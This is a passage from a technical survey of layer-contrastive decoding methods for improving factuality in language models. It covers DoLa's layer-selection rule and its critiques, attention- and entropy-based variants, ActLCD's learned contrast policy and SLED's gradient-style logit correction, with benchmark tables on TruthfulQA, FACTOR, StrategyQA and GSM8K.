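| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 / 22.7 | 63.6 / 31.2 | 62.0 / 31.7 | 64.6 / 34.3 |

Layer 0 alone produces about 90% of DoLa's gain on MC2 at every model size, and between 67% and 84% of its gain on MC3. Layer 0 has no access to the question or the misconception behind it, so subtracting its prediction cannot work by removing an early, mistaken answer.

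Most of the measured gain on MC2 must therefore come from something that contrasts with layer 0 and contrasts with the upper layers have in common. It might be a general penalty on words that are likely in any context, or an effect of scoring without the softmax. The remaining gain, up to 4.6 points on MC3, could reflect a good choice of layer. On LLaMA-7B, the fixed layer 30 scores 7.9 points higher on MC3 than the top bucket, so the choice of layer does seem to matter, even if the rule does not choose the best one.

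When all even layers are candidates, the scores are close to those for layer 0 alone, especially on MC3. This may be because the rule selects layer 0 for most tokens whenever it is a candidate, as it did for the ordinary words in the CoNLL sentences.

### Why more candidates can hurt

At all four model sizes, MC3 is lower when the rule chooses from the whole network than when it chooses only from the top bucket. Zhang and colleagues see this kind of result as evidence of a fundamental flaw in the rule. If the layer with the largest JSD were the best premature layer, they argue, adding candidates should improve the results or leave them unchanged, because it can only raise the largest JSD or leave it the same. But in their test of LLaMA-2-7B on a tenth of GSM8K, DoLa did worse with layers 0 to 31 as candidates than with layers 0 to 15.

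The logic is sound as far as it goes. A drop in accuracy shows that, for at least some tokens, the layer with the larger JSD is the worse choice, and an unreadable layer can easily have the largest JSD. DoLa as a whole is still defensible, because its bucket removes bad candidates before an imperfect rule is applied, and many useful methods work this way. But much of the credit then goes to the validation step that chose the bucket.

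The smaller set already contains layer 0, so the larger set can change the outcome only when the rule selects an upper layer. These selections therefore hurt accuracy on GSM8K. They occur when the prediction is still changing late in the network, the same cases that DoLa identifies as promising in its heat map.

Zhang and colleagues' full results suggest that the problem can be much larger in bigger models. Their main comparison gave DoLa every early layer as a candidate. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-13B fell from 28.66% with plain decoding to 18.88% with DoLa, and LLaMA-2-70B fell from 56.33% to 43.37%. Their appendix includes results from Yung-Sung Chuang, DoLa's first author, who used a restricted set of early layers. With DoLa, the 13B model then scored 28.81% and the 70B model 56.94%, both slightly above plain decoding.

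The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues ran their reasoning tests without a repetition penalty, and DoLa normally uses one of 1.2. If Chuang's runs included it, some of the gap comes from the penalty. On StrategyQA, adding the penalty raised DoLa's accuracy with LLaMA-2-13B from 65.55% to 67.16%. That change is small next to a gap of ten points, but GSM8K may react differently. LLaMA-2-7B, the model in the original objection, shows no loss on the full test, with 14.71% for all layers and 14.63% for the restricted set. The 13B and 70B results therefore support the objection better than the example that Zhang and colleagues chose.

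The choice of candidate layers also affects how to read comparisons with DoLa. In their main tables, for example, Zhang and colleagues ran DoLa with all layers as candidates, a version that Chuang and colleagues had already found weaker than the one with buckets.

### What each candidate costs

A larger candidate set also slows decoding because each candidate adds an early exit and a JSD calculation. The table gives the time per token in milliseconds. The first four rows come from Chuang and colleagues and the last three from Zhang and colleagues. The candidate counts for the first four rows are based on the assumption that the timing runs used a standard bucket.

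| Model | Candidate layers | Plain decoding | DoLa | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 8 | 45.4 | 48.0 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-13B | 10 | 77.3 | 83.1 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA-33B | 10 | 146.7 | 156.7 | 1.07 |
| LLaMA-65B | 10 | 321.6 | 324.9 | 1.01 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 23.6 | 29.9 | 1.27 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 30.4 | 39.6 | 1.30 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80 | 82.6 | 136.4 | 1.65 |

For the two 7B models, the extra time is about 0.3 milliseconds per candidate in the first test and 0.2 in the second. These figures are consistent with a cost that grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, given the difference in hardware. Chuang and colleagues used Nvidia V100 processors, and Zhang and colleagues used the newer, faster A100. Faster hardware also makes the overhead look larger as a ratio, because plain decoding takes less time. The 6.3 milliseconds that DoLa added to LLaMA-2-7B would have been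 only 14% of plain decoding time on the older machines.

Each extra candidate layer should also add relatively more compute in newer models with large vocabularies. In LLaMA-7B, the vocabulary head is a 4,096 by 32,000 matrix, about 2% of the model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary four times as large, and its head makes up about 6.5% of the weights.

SLED has to make the same early exits, so most of its computation is the same as that of DoLa with all layers. It then adjusts the scores of a set number of top tokens, and its running time depends slightly on that number. On LLaMA-2-7B, SLED took 30.4 milliseconds per token when it adjusted 5 scores and 34.6 when it adjusted 100. Zhang and colleagues report an increase over DoLa of 0.1% to 10%, although their own figures imply 16% on this model with 100 scores, a setting they call atypical.

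DoLa needs little extra memory. During decoding, LLaMA-7B used 2.5% more memory than its weights alone with plain decoding and 3.6% more with DoLa. A fixed premature layer adds the least overhead during decoding because it needs only one extra pass through the vocabulary head and no JSD calculation, but finding that layer takes 16 to 40 validation runs.

### Presets in the Transformers library

Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running language models, offers DoLa's buckets as named presets, so a user can skip validation. The user sets the "dola_layers" option to "low", "high" or a list of layer numbers. The library does not choose between low and high automatically.

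Hugging Face's code translates the two names as follows:

- In models with up to 40 layers, "low" means every second layer in the lower half, starting from layer 0, and "high" means every second layer in the upper half.
- In deeper models, "low" means every second layer among the first 20, and "high" means every second layer among the last 20.
- If the model has tied embeddings, meaning that the word vectors and the vocabulary head share the same weights, "low" starts at layer 2. An early exit from layer 0 would mostly give back the input token.

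For the four LLaMA models, these presets exactly match the buckets that scored best in validation. The middle buckets have no names, so a user who wants one has to list its layers. The share of the network that the presets cover varies between models. For example, "high" is the upper half of a 32-layer model but only the top quarter of an 80-layer one.

Based on the DoLa experiments, the documentation for the original code, Hugging Face's *Generate*, recommends "high" for short-answer tasks such as TruthfulQA and "low" for long-answer tasks, among which it lists GSM8K, StrategyQA, FACTOR and Vicuna QA. It also recommends a repetition penalty of 1.2, and the software displays a warning if the penalty is lower. It advises against using DoLa on small models like GPT-2.

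This is sensible advice for the original LLaMA models, but users can apply the presets to almost any standard text-generation model, including families on which nobody has validated them. The example on Hugging Face's current DoLa page uses the "high" preset with Qwen3-0.6B, which has a different design and less than a tenth of LLaMA-7B's parameters. A user with even a few dozen test questions would do well to try both presets.

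In an example from the original documentation, changing the list of candidate layers changed the answer. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-7B with plain decoding gave the popular but wrong date of July 4, 1776. With the "high" setting, it began with July 4 and then added that the delegates signed on August 2. With only layers 28 and 30 as candidates, it gave August 2 straight away. The last run also used the repetition penalty and the "high" run did not, so the layers may not be the only cause of the difference. The result is still consistent with the finding that layer 30 was the best fixed choice for this model on TruthfulQA.

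Users can run the fixed-layer version in the same way. If the list contains a single layer, the code skips the JSD calculation and always contrasts with that layer.

DoLa is no longer a standard part of the library. Hugging Face's *Generation* reference page, from the time of version 5.8.1, does not list it among the built-in decoding methods. Hugging Face now distributes it as a separate add-on that works with version 4.56 or later and keeps the old presets.

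## Other signals for choosing a layer and for when to contrast

Several later methods keep DoLa's contrast between the last layer and one premature layer, but choose the premature layer by which tokens it attends to or how certain its prediction is, instead of by the Jensen–Shannon rule. Others change when they apply the contrast or how strong it is, because a word that the model only has to copy from the question may need no correction.

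### Choosing by attention

Attention is the mechanism through which a layer draws on earlier tokens. Each layer of LLaMA-7B has 32 attention heads, and at every position each head divides a total weight of one among the tokens so far. Sakai and colleagues average these weights over a layer's heads. In the formulas below, a_j(i) is the share of attention that layer j gives to token i when the model is about to predict the next token, and N is the last layer. They tested three ways of choosing the premature layer M from a bucket:

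- Attention-JSD: M = the layer j with the largest JSD(a_N, a_j)
- Highest attention entropy: M = the layer j with the largest H(a_j)
- Lowest attention entropy: M = the layer j with the smallest H(a_j)

H(a_j) = −Σ a_j(i) · ln a_j(i)

The sum is over the tokens so far. With four tokens, evenly spread attention has an entropy of 1.39, and attention that puts 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17.

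The case for these rules is mostly empirical. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a layer whose attention differs from the last layer's may be at a different stage of the computation. They tested both high and low attention entropy, hypothesizing that either broad or narrow attention could be a useful cue.

Once the program has chosen a layer, everything else works as in DoLa. The table gives MC2 then MC3 scores on TruthfulQA for nine of the paper's ten models. It omits Gemma-2-2B, which behaves abnormally under contrast.

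| Model | Plain decoding | DoLa | Attention-JSD | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4 / 20.6 | 56.5 / 30.5 | 56.2 / 29.3 | 55.4 / 28.8 | 62.8 / 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.7 / 22.4 | 59.0 / 32.9 | 61.5 / 36.0 | 60.4 / 35.4 | 60.7 / 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 47.1 / 24.6 | 57.7 / 33.0 | 57.5 / 33.1 | 57.8 / 33.3 | 57.6 / 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5 / 24.8 | 58.7 / 32.7 | 59.0 / 33.8 | 59.7 / 34.6 | 59.2 / 33.9 |
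| Gemma-7B | 47.5 / 24.6 | 57.7 / 31.1 | 57.7 / 31.2 | 57.6 / 30.9 | 58.2 / 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 / 25.6 | 56.3 / 29.9 | 56.4 / 30.1 | 56.3 / 29.9 | 56.3 / 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 / 26.3 | 57.4 / 30.6 | 57.5 / 30.6 | 57.4 / 30.6 | 57.4 / 30.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.5 / 23.9 | 55.9 / 29.7 | 55.9 / 29.5 | 55.9 / 29.6 | 56.0 / 29.8 |
| Phi-2 | 42.8 / 21.9 | 55.5 / 30.3 | 55.1 / 28.2 | 53.3 / 28.7 | 59.5 / 34.8 |

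The largest gain is on LLaMA-7B, where the lowest-entropy rule scores about six points higher than DoLa on both measures. The layers that each rule picks may partly explain this. Attention-JSD, like DoLa, picks layer 16 in over 80% of cases, and the two methods score about the same. The lowest-entropy rule spreads its choices over layers 22 to 30. Layer 30, Chuang and colleagues' best fixed layer for this model, scored higher than any of the attention rules. The attention signal may therefore help mainly by moving the choice to later layers, which a fixed layer can do more simply.

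These absolute scores are not strictly comparable across the two papers. For LLaMA-7B on MC2, Sakai and colleagues' run of DoLa reaches 56.5, while the original paper reports 63.8, although the plain-decoding scores nearly agree. This seven-point gap is larger than the gain claimed for the new rule.

On Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, all four rules score within 0.3 points of each other, even where they use different parts of the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, DoLa worked with layers 0 to 15 and Attention-JSD with layers 16 to 31. If the early exits in these models are nearly flat, as *PruneCD* found for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it makes little difference which one is subtracted. The gain of 8 to 11 points over plain decoding on MC2 would then have to come from something other than the premature layer's prediction, such as the plausibility constraint or the missing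 softmax.

The choice of layer also seems to matter little on FACTOR. The attention rules cannot use layer 0, which comes before any attention, but they score between 62.0% and 62.6% on the Wikipedia set with LLaMA-7B, compared with 62.1% for DoLa, whose bucket includes layer 0. On the news set, they beat DoLa by 1.7 to 2.0 points, or roughly 20 of 1,036 examples, with the two largest LLaMA models. Sakai and colleagues ran both models with their weights rounded to 8 bits to save memory.

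Rules with similar average scores can get different questions right. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa and the highest-entropy rule differ by at most 0.3 points on MC2 and MC3. On MC1, both answer 150 of the 817 questions correctly, DoLa alone gets another 111, and the highest-entropy rule alone gets another 87. The choice of layer therefore affects whether the answer is correct for about a quarter of the questions, but most of these differences cancel out in the total.

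#### One head out of 32

Sakai and colleagues then tested whether some heads give a better signal than the average of all heads. For LLaMA-7B, they picked the three heads whose layer choices agreed least with the average and applied the lowest-entropy rule to them. Head 6 alone scored 38.4 on MC3 and the three heads together scored 38.1, compared with 36.8 for all the heads in that experiment.

If someone scores 32 heads on the test questions and reports the best one, its score will be too high on average, because it partly reflects luck on those questions. Sakai and colleagues reduced this risk by shortlisting heads for their disagreement rather than their scores. They also scored all 32 heads on five random subsets of 100 questions each. Head 6 came first in three subsets and second in another, but outside the top three in the fifth.

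If all the heads were equally good and the subsets did not overlap, the chance of some head winning at least three of the five would be about 1%. Head 6 is therefore probably better than average on TruthfulQA. But the subsets all come from the same 817 questions, so they don't show whether the advantage carries over to another test. A fairer experiment would be to choose the head on half of the questions, score it on the other half, and then test it on FACTOR.

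The attention rules take little computation, which makes such experiments easy. In principle, they require only one early exit per token, for the layer already chosen, while DoLa requires one for every candidate layer. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA-7B took 0.84 seconds per question with plain decoding, 1.03 with DoLa, 1.06 with Attention-JSD, 0.96 with the highest-entropy rule and 1.00 with the lowest-entropy rule. The two entropy rules require the same arithmetic, so the 0.04-second difference between them is probably noise. The 0.03-second differences between DoLa and both Attention-JSD and the lowest-entropy rule may be noise too.

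### Choosing by entropy and extrapolating past the last layer

The JSD rule scores each candidate layer by its distance from the final prediction, which is a poor reference point if it is wrong. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, therefore make two changes. They choose the premature layer by the entropy of its early-exit distribution, without reference to the last layer, and they try to improve the final prediction before the contrast.

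The entropy formula is the same as for attention, except that the sum runs over the vocabulary. Das and colleagues pick the candidate with the lowest entropy for open-ended prompts and the one with the highest for factual prompts. They label whole benchmarks rather than individual prompts, treating TruthfulQA as open-ended and FACTOR, StrategyQA and GSM8K as factual, so the direction of the rule is another setting to fix for each kind of task.

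They based this split on 100 prompts from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On the TruthfulQA prompts, LLaMA-7B's upper layers had low, steady entropy, which they interpreted as overconfidence. They concluded that the useful premature layer for such prompts is high in the network.

Choosing a layer by its entropy removes the dependence on the final layer, but it also ignores whether the two layers disagree. In the invented example of Seattle and Olympia, the highest-entropy rule would pick the unreadable layer C. The lowest-entropy rule would pick B if the leftover probability is spread over more than a dozen tokens. Contrasting with either layer gives the wrong answer, Seattle.

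Extrapolation works as follows:

1. The program measures the JSD between the last two layers and the JSD between the two layers before that pair's end, that is, between the second-last and third-last. If the relative change from the earlier value to the later one exceeds a set threshold, it goes on to step 2. Otherwise it keeps the final prediction as it is.
2. It takes the most probable tokens and looks up their probabilities at each of roughly the last ten layers.
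3. It keeps only the tokens whose probability rises steadily or falls steadily over those layers.
4. It fits a straight line to each remaining token's probabilities, with the layer number as the horizontal axis.
5. It reads off each line at an imaginary layer beyond the end of the network, usually five layers further on.
6. It adjusts the new values so that these tokens stay at the top of the distribution, although their order may change, and merges them with the unchanged probabilities of all other tokens.

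Suppose Olympia's probability rises by 0.03 per layer, from 0.13 at layer 23 to 0.40 at layer 32, while Seattle's falls by 0.01 per layer, from 0.54 to 0.45. Extending both lines five more layers gives 0.55 for Olympia and 0.40 for Seattle, so Olympia ranks first even before the program subtracts anything.

A straight line is only a rough model of a probability, and extending it too far removes the gain. In tests on LLaMA-7B and 13B, accuracy rose with the first few imaginary layers and then dropped quickly, because unwanted tokens also rose to the top of the ranking. On LLaMA-7B, extrapolation affected only 9.9% of tokens on TruthfulQA, 5.4% on GSM8K and fewer than 2% on FACTOR and StrategyQA. The full method took 8% longer than plain decoding, compared with 6% for DoLa.

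The ablation on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B separates the two changes:

| Premature layer | Extrapolation | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain decoding) | No | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| None | Yes | 26.8 | 48.4 | 23.5 |
| Largest JSD (DoLa) | No | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| Largest JSD | Yes | 34.3 | 62.8 | 33.6 |
| Lowest entropy | No | 32.7 | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| Lowest entropy | Yes | 36.1 | 63.7 | 37.0 |
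| Highest entropy | Yes | 30.2 | 58.1 | 30.5 |
| Layer 0 | Yes | 31.3 | 61.2 | 29.8 |
| Random | Yes | 29.3 | 56.7 | 27.4 |
| Lowest entropy | Every token | 30.5 | 54.4 | 29.5 |

On its own, the entropy rule does no better than DoLa, scoring half a point higher on MC1 but 1.4 points lower on MC2 and 1.9 lower on MC3. Extrapolation adds 1.5 points on MC3 to DoLa but 6.8 to the entropy rule, so nearly all of the method's advantage depends on combining the entropy rule with extrapolation. Das and colleagues say that extrapolation makes the last layer more mature. That would explain why both rules gain, but not why the entropy rule gains more than four times as much. With one model and one test, chance may account for part of the difference.

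The DoLa scores in this table match Chuang and colleagues' published scores to the decimal, so they were probably copied from the original paper. Sakai and colleagues got scores far from these when they ran DoLa themselves, so a difference of one or two points between a copied score and a new one means little. Comparisons among the new runs are more reliable. They show that choosing the layer with the highest entropy is clearly the wrong approach on TruthfulQA and that extrapolating every token removes the benefit.

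### Learning when to contrast

DoLa contrasts at every token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* that this harms long answers. In one of their examples, the model only needs to restate the facts of an arithmetic problem in its first sentence, but DoLa makes it start calculating immediately. An early mistake like this then makes the rest of the answer go wrong. Their method, ActLCD, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small extra network, called a policy, to switch the contrast on or off at each token.

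They set this up as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a policy learns to take the actions that earn the most reward:

- The state consists of hidden states and logits from several layers, computed from the text so far.
- The action is 1 (contrast the layers) or 0 (use the ordinary prediction).
- The reward is +1 for contrasting where the labels call for it, +2 for rightly leaving a token alone, −1 for contrasting without need and −5 for failing to contrast where it was needed.
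- The labels come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It reads the model's answer next to a reference answer and marks the false parts, and a matching program then converts these passages into labels for single tokens.

Training has two stages. First, a network learns to imitate the labels. Then a second network learns to estimate the total future reward of each action, and the policy can choose only from actions to which the imitation network gives a high enough probability. This keeps the policy from relying on estimates for situations that the training data hardly covers.

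For a single token with probability p of belonging to a false passage, these rewards give contrasting an expected reward of 2p − 1 and leaving the token alone an expected reward of 2 − 7p. Contrasting therefore has the higher expected reward when p exceeds one third. With these rewards, the policy caught 90.6% of the tokens that needed contrast, compared with 61.0% under a default set of rewards.

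The contribution of the reinforcement learning is less clear. The training text is fixed, so the policy's actions don't change which token comes next. If the reward depends only on the current token's label, the optimal policy takes the best action at each token separately, and a classifier with a threshold of one third would approximate the same policy. Comparing the finished policy with the imitation network alone would show how much the reinforcement learning adds.

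The labels also mark where the model made a mistake, while the policy has to identify where contrast would prevent one. These sometimes differ, because a model that has never learned a fact will get it wrong with or without contrast.

Even so, the results are good. The table shows the change from greedy decoding in percentage points, in the order DoLa / SLED / ActLCD. The TruthfulQA score is the average truth score times the average information score, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

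| Model | TruthfulQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.8 / −0.5 / +16.8 | +1.4 / −0.4 / +7.5 | +0.2 / +0.7 / +7.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | −7.6 / −14.2 / +1.3 | −2.2 / +0.9 / +3.0 | −3.1 / +0.8 / +3.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +13.9 / +0.1 / +19.8 | −2.5 / −0.1 / +0.4 | −2.1 / +0.4 / +5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +13.7 / +1.3 / +15.3 | −1.3 / +0.1 / +2.5 | −0.9 / +0.8 / +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +2.3 / −2.6 / +8.1 | +1.0 / +0.2 / +6.9 | −4.2 / −1.4 / +0.5 |

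DoLa lowers accuracy on GSM8K for four of the five models and on StrategyQA for three. ActLCD raises it in every case. Since ActLCD uses the same kind of contrast, these results support the claim that contrasting at the wrong tokens damages reasoning.

The effect is smaller on LongFact, where answers can run to more than a thousand tokens. On a sample of 120 prompts, ActLCD raised a combined measure of precision and recall by 0.2 to 3.3 points in four models and lowered it by 1.5 points in GLM-4-9B. In a programming test that measures how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, ActLCD had the lowest error rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was GLM-4-9B on JavaScript, where ActLCD's error rate was 13.1%, compared with 9.6% for greedy decoding.

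ActLCD has an advantage over DoLa and SLED because it learns from labelled mistakes. However, its annotation prompts draw on TruthfulQA's own questions and reference answers, and TruthfulQA has no separate training set, so it is uncertain how much of the 19.8-point gain on Mistral-7B would carry over to unrelated questions. ActLCD also requires training, whereas part of the original idea's appeal was that it needed none. The policy adds about 3 to 4 milliseconds per token to DoLa's running time, an increase of 3% to 5%, and saves no time when it skips the contrast.

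*ALW* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also adapts the contrast for reasoning. It attributes unstable predictions to noise that builds up from layer to layer, and adjusts the contrast dynamically to separate the noise of shallow layers from the useful signal of deep ones. It reports a 48% improvement on GSM8K with LLaMA-7B and a gain of 5.2 points with LLaMA-65B on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The 48% is presumably relative. Chuang and colleagues measured 10.8% accuracy with plain decoding, so a 48% improvement would bring it to about 16%, on a model and test where DoLa made almost no difference.

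### Contrasting more when the model is unsure

A much simpler way to decide when to contrast is to use the model's confidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried contrasting only when confidence was above a threshold of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.85. On StrategyQA, this scored below greedy decoding in four of the five models at every threshold, and far below ActLCD in most. But this is an odd version of the idea, because when the top token's probability is high, the plausibility constraint leaves few or no other candidates, so contrasting can change little. Mistral-7B also scored exactly 71.00% at all three thresholds and with ordinary DoLa, which is hard to explain if the threshold had any effect.

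The opposite rule, contrasting more when the model is unsure, has better support. It comes from a different architecture. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, study looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times over instead of stacking many different layers. They contrast the prediction after the last pass with the one after the first:

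z′ = z_R + ω · (z_R − z_1)

Here z_R and z_1 are the logits after the last and the first pass, and ω is the strength of the contrast. In the adaptive version, the strength depends on the gap between the two largest probabilities, p₁ and p₂, in the ordinary final prediction:

ω = ω_max · (1 − (p₁ − p₂))

The contrast has its full strength when the top two tokens are tied. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 and the next 0.03, the strength falls to 8% of the maximum. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters solved 61.9% of the problems with plain decoding, 70.6% with a fixed ω and 73.3% with the adaptive one. On the 2025 problems, the fixed strength did better than the adaptive one, with 58.3% against 56.9%. Over seven multiple-choice tests, the adaptive version scored higher on average in six of seven model settings,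 though often by less than a point.

Liu and colleagues sorted the questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science test, by the model's certainty, measured by how close its two best options were. In four models, a fixed contrast added between 6.4 and 13.3 points on the least certain fifth of the questions and at most 0.4 on the most certain fifth.

*The Alignment Paradox* reports a similar result for ordinary models. It tested 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, requiring that at least 97% of the correct answers stay correct. The best settings produced a net gain of two to four correct answers. Stronger contrast made things worse, and in one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, subtracting a late layer made 99% of the correct answers wrong. A better rule for when to contrast cannot do much about confident errors, because the model shows no sign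 that anything is wrong.

Looped models also provide evidence about DoLa's idea of using the farthest layer. In Huginn, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the prediction farthest from the final one was the best to subtract. Contrasting with the first pass raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 3.07 points, while contrasting with the sixteenth, which was already close to the final prediction, raised it by only 0.17. Every pass uses the same layers, so the early states are much easier to read than in an ordinary transformer. This suggests that distance from the final prediction is a sensible signal when early predictions are meaningful, and that DoLa's rule fails largely because many early predictions aren't meaningful.

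### When the bucket stays the same

All of the layer-selection rules still need a bucket, the range of layers they choose from. Sakai and colleagues chose a bucket for each rule by validation, as Chuang and colleagues did, and they list this requirement among their method's limitations. A new rule can therefore beat DoLa simply because validation selected a different bucket for it.

Excluding Gemma-2-2B, an attention rule used the same bucket as DoLa in 16 cases on TruthfulQA, and it had the higher MC3 in ten of them. The lowest-entropy rule did best. It shared DoLa's bucket in LLaMA-7B, 13B and 65B and in Phi-2, where it gained 6.0, 1.3, 1.2 and 4.5 points on MC3, respectively. In the same four models, it scored 0.3 to 4.1 points lower than DoLa on MC1. A better signal can thus change the scores within a fixed bucket, but here it ranked true answers better overall while picking the single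 best one less often.

A new signal should also beat a fixed layer. The next table compares the full method of Das and colleagues, including its entropy rule and extrapolation, with the results from the DoLa paper. Each cell lists the results for the fixed layer, DoLa and the full method, in that order.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC3 | FACTOR Wikipedia | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.0 / 32.1 / 37.0 | 62.7 / 62.2 / 63.1 | 10.2 / 10.5 / 11.0 |
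| LLaMA-13B | 38.4 / 34.8 / 37.9 | 65.8 / 66.2 / 66.7 | 19.5 / 18.0 / 19.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 33.7 / 34.0 / 35.2 | 71.3 / 70.3 / 70.8 | 33.7 / 35.5 / 38.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 35.7 / 34.3 / 34.6 | 73.5 / 72.4 / 72.7 | 51.8 / 54.0 / 54.6 |

The full method beats DoLa in all twelve comparisons but beats the fixed layer in only six. Three of those six are on GSM8K, where the fixed layer was weak. Das and colleagues also divided the layers of LLaMA-13B and 33B into narrower buckets than DoLa's. The top bucket of the 33B model, for example, covers layers 45 to 59 instead of 40 to 59. Part of the gain over DoLa at these sizes may therefore come from the buckets.

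The evidence is stronger for changing when to contrast. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran DoLa and ActLCD with both the low and the high bucket of layers on validation questions from StrategyQA and GSM8K. The better bucket differed between models even on the same task, but ActLCD beat DoLa with either bucket in all five models. Its advantage on reasoning therefore does not depend on which bucket is used, but ActLCD needs labelled mistakes to learn from.

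## SLED: a bounded correction drawn from all layers

DoLa and the variants described so far subtract one premature layer at a time, so they need a rule or a validation run to choose that layer. Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) instead compares the last layer with all the earlier ones, combines these comparisons into one estimate of the next token, and moves the final logits a limited distance towards that estimate. Zhang and colleagues from Duke University and Google Research presented the method at NeurIPS 2024.

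### Layers as steps downhill

SLED takes its reasoning from training. Engineers train a language model by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the real next token:

L(logits) = KL( P_real ‖ softmax(logits / τ) )

P_real is the true distribution of the next token. The temperature τ sharpens or flattens the prediction and has no effect at 1. The gradient of this loss points in the direction of steepest increase, so moving the logits against it could improve the prediction if P_real were known. P_real is unknown when the model is in use, so SLED estimates it from the layers.

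The estimate depends on the assumption that the final logits should usually have a lower loss than the logits of an early layer n, because training compares only the last layer's output with real text. If so, moving from layer n to the last layer N lowers the loss, and the reverse difference, logits_n − logits_N, points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the loss at layer n. SLED can therefore test each likely token by computing what the gradient would be if that token were correct and measuring how closely it aligns with the difference.

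Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption in two ways. On 200 true statements from FACTOR, the final layer of three LLaMA-2 models had a lower loss than any early layer. They also compared the difference with the true gradient for 10,000 token and layer combinations, and found that the angle between them was usually below 90 degrees.

The angle check adds little to the loss check. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the logits, so the angle is always below 90 degrees when the last layer has the lower loss. Both checks also measure average behavior, while SLED is meant to help in cases where the final prediction is wrong.

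### From differences to new logits

SLED works only on the k tokens with the highest final logits. For each new token of text, it has three phases:

1. For every early layer n and every top-k token i, the program computes the cosine similarity between logits_n − logits_N and P_n − e_i. Here P_n is layer n's early-exit distribution, and e_i is a list with a 1 for token i and a 0 for every other token. P_n − e_i has the same direction as the gradient at layer n would have if token i were correct. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The program replaces negative values with zero and squares the rest.
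2. It adds up each token's squared cosines over all early layers and divides by the total for all top-k tokens. This gives the latent distribution, m.
3. It moves the final logit of each top-k token towards m, and gives every other token a very low logit, such as −1000.

In symbols:

s_n(i) = [ max( cos( logits_n − logits_N , P_n − e_i ), 0 ) ]²

m(i) = Σ_n s_n(i) / Σ_n Σ_j s_n(j)

new logit(i) = logit_N(i) − α · ( p(i) − m(i) ) / τ

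Here p(i) is the final layer's probability for token i. The last line is one step of gradient descent on the KL divergence between m and the final prediction. A token's logit rises if its probability is higher under m than in the final layer, and falls if it is lower. Zhang and colleagues call α the evolution rate and k the evolution scale.

A layer whose difference aligns well with some token's gradient contributes larger numbers to the sums, so it counts for more. In one GSM8K problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat left out the overtime rate and wrote that five extra hours earn 5 x $10 = $50. After "10", its final layer ranked "=" first. The latent estimates from layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26 all ranked "x" first, which leads to the correct $60. Of the layers shown, only layer 31's estimate ranked "=" first, and its weight was lower.

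### Why a rising token scores well

Multiplying out the top half of the cosine shows what SLED rewards:

(logits_n − logits_N) · (P_n − e_i) = rise(i) − average rise

A token's rise is its final logit minus its logit at layer n. A token gets a positive score if its rise exceeds the average rise, in which each token is weighted by its probability at layer n. If the logits are log probabilities, the rise is the log ratio that DoLa uses, so both methods start from the same quantity but use it differently.

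We can reuse the invented example, with layer A as the only early layer, log probabilities as logits, and both α and τ set to 1. We count all the other tokens as a single token.

| Token | Final layer | Layer A | Rise | Cosine | m | After SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All other tokens | 0.15 | 0.50 | −1.20 | −0.44 (clipped to 0) | 0.00 | 0.12 |

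The average change is −0.50, because half of layer A's probability is on tokens that later fell. Seattle's cosine is therefore slightly positive, although its probability did not change. Olympia's cosine is about three times Seattle's, so squaring makes its m about eleven times as large. In the last phase, Olympia's logit rises by 0.52, from −0.92 to −0.40, and Seattle's falls by 0.37, from −0.80 to −1.17. Olympia overtakes Seattle and ends with a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.89 under DoLa.

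With layer B alone, SLED fails as DoLa did and gives Seattle 0.62. Pooling layers A and B puts Olympia ahead again, but only by 0.45 to 0.43.

The benefit of pooling is clearer with the unreadable layer C. When A and C are both candidates, the Jensen–Shannon rule picks C, and Seattle wins. SLED uses both layers, and because C supports the two cities almost equally, A determines the result and Olympia wins by 0.51 to 0.37. With all three layers in the pool, Seattle stays ahead by less than half a percentage point, and raising α to 2 puts Olympia in front. SLED avoids having to choose a layer, but its result still depends on how many of the layers are informative.

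### How far a logit can move

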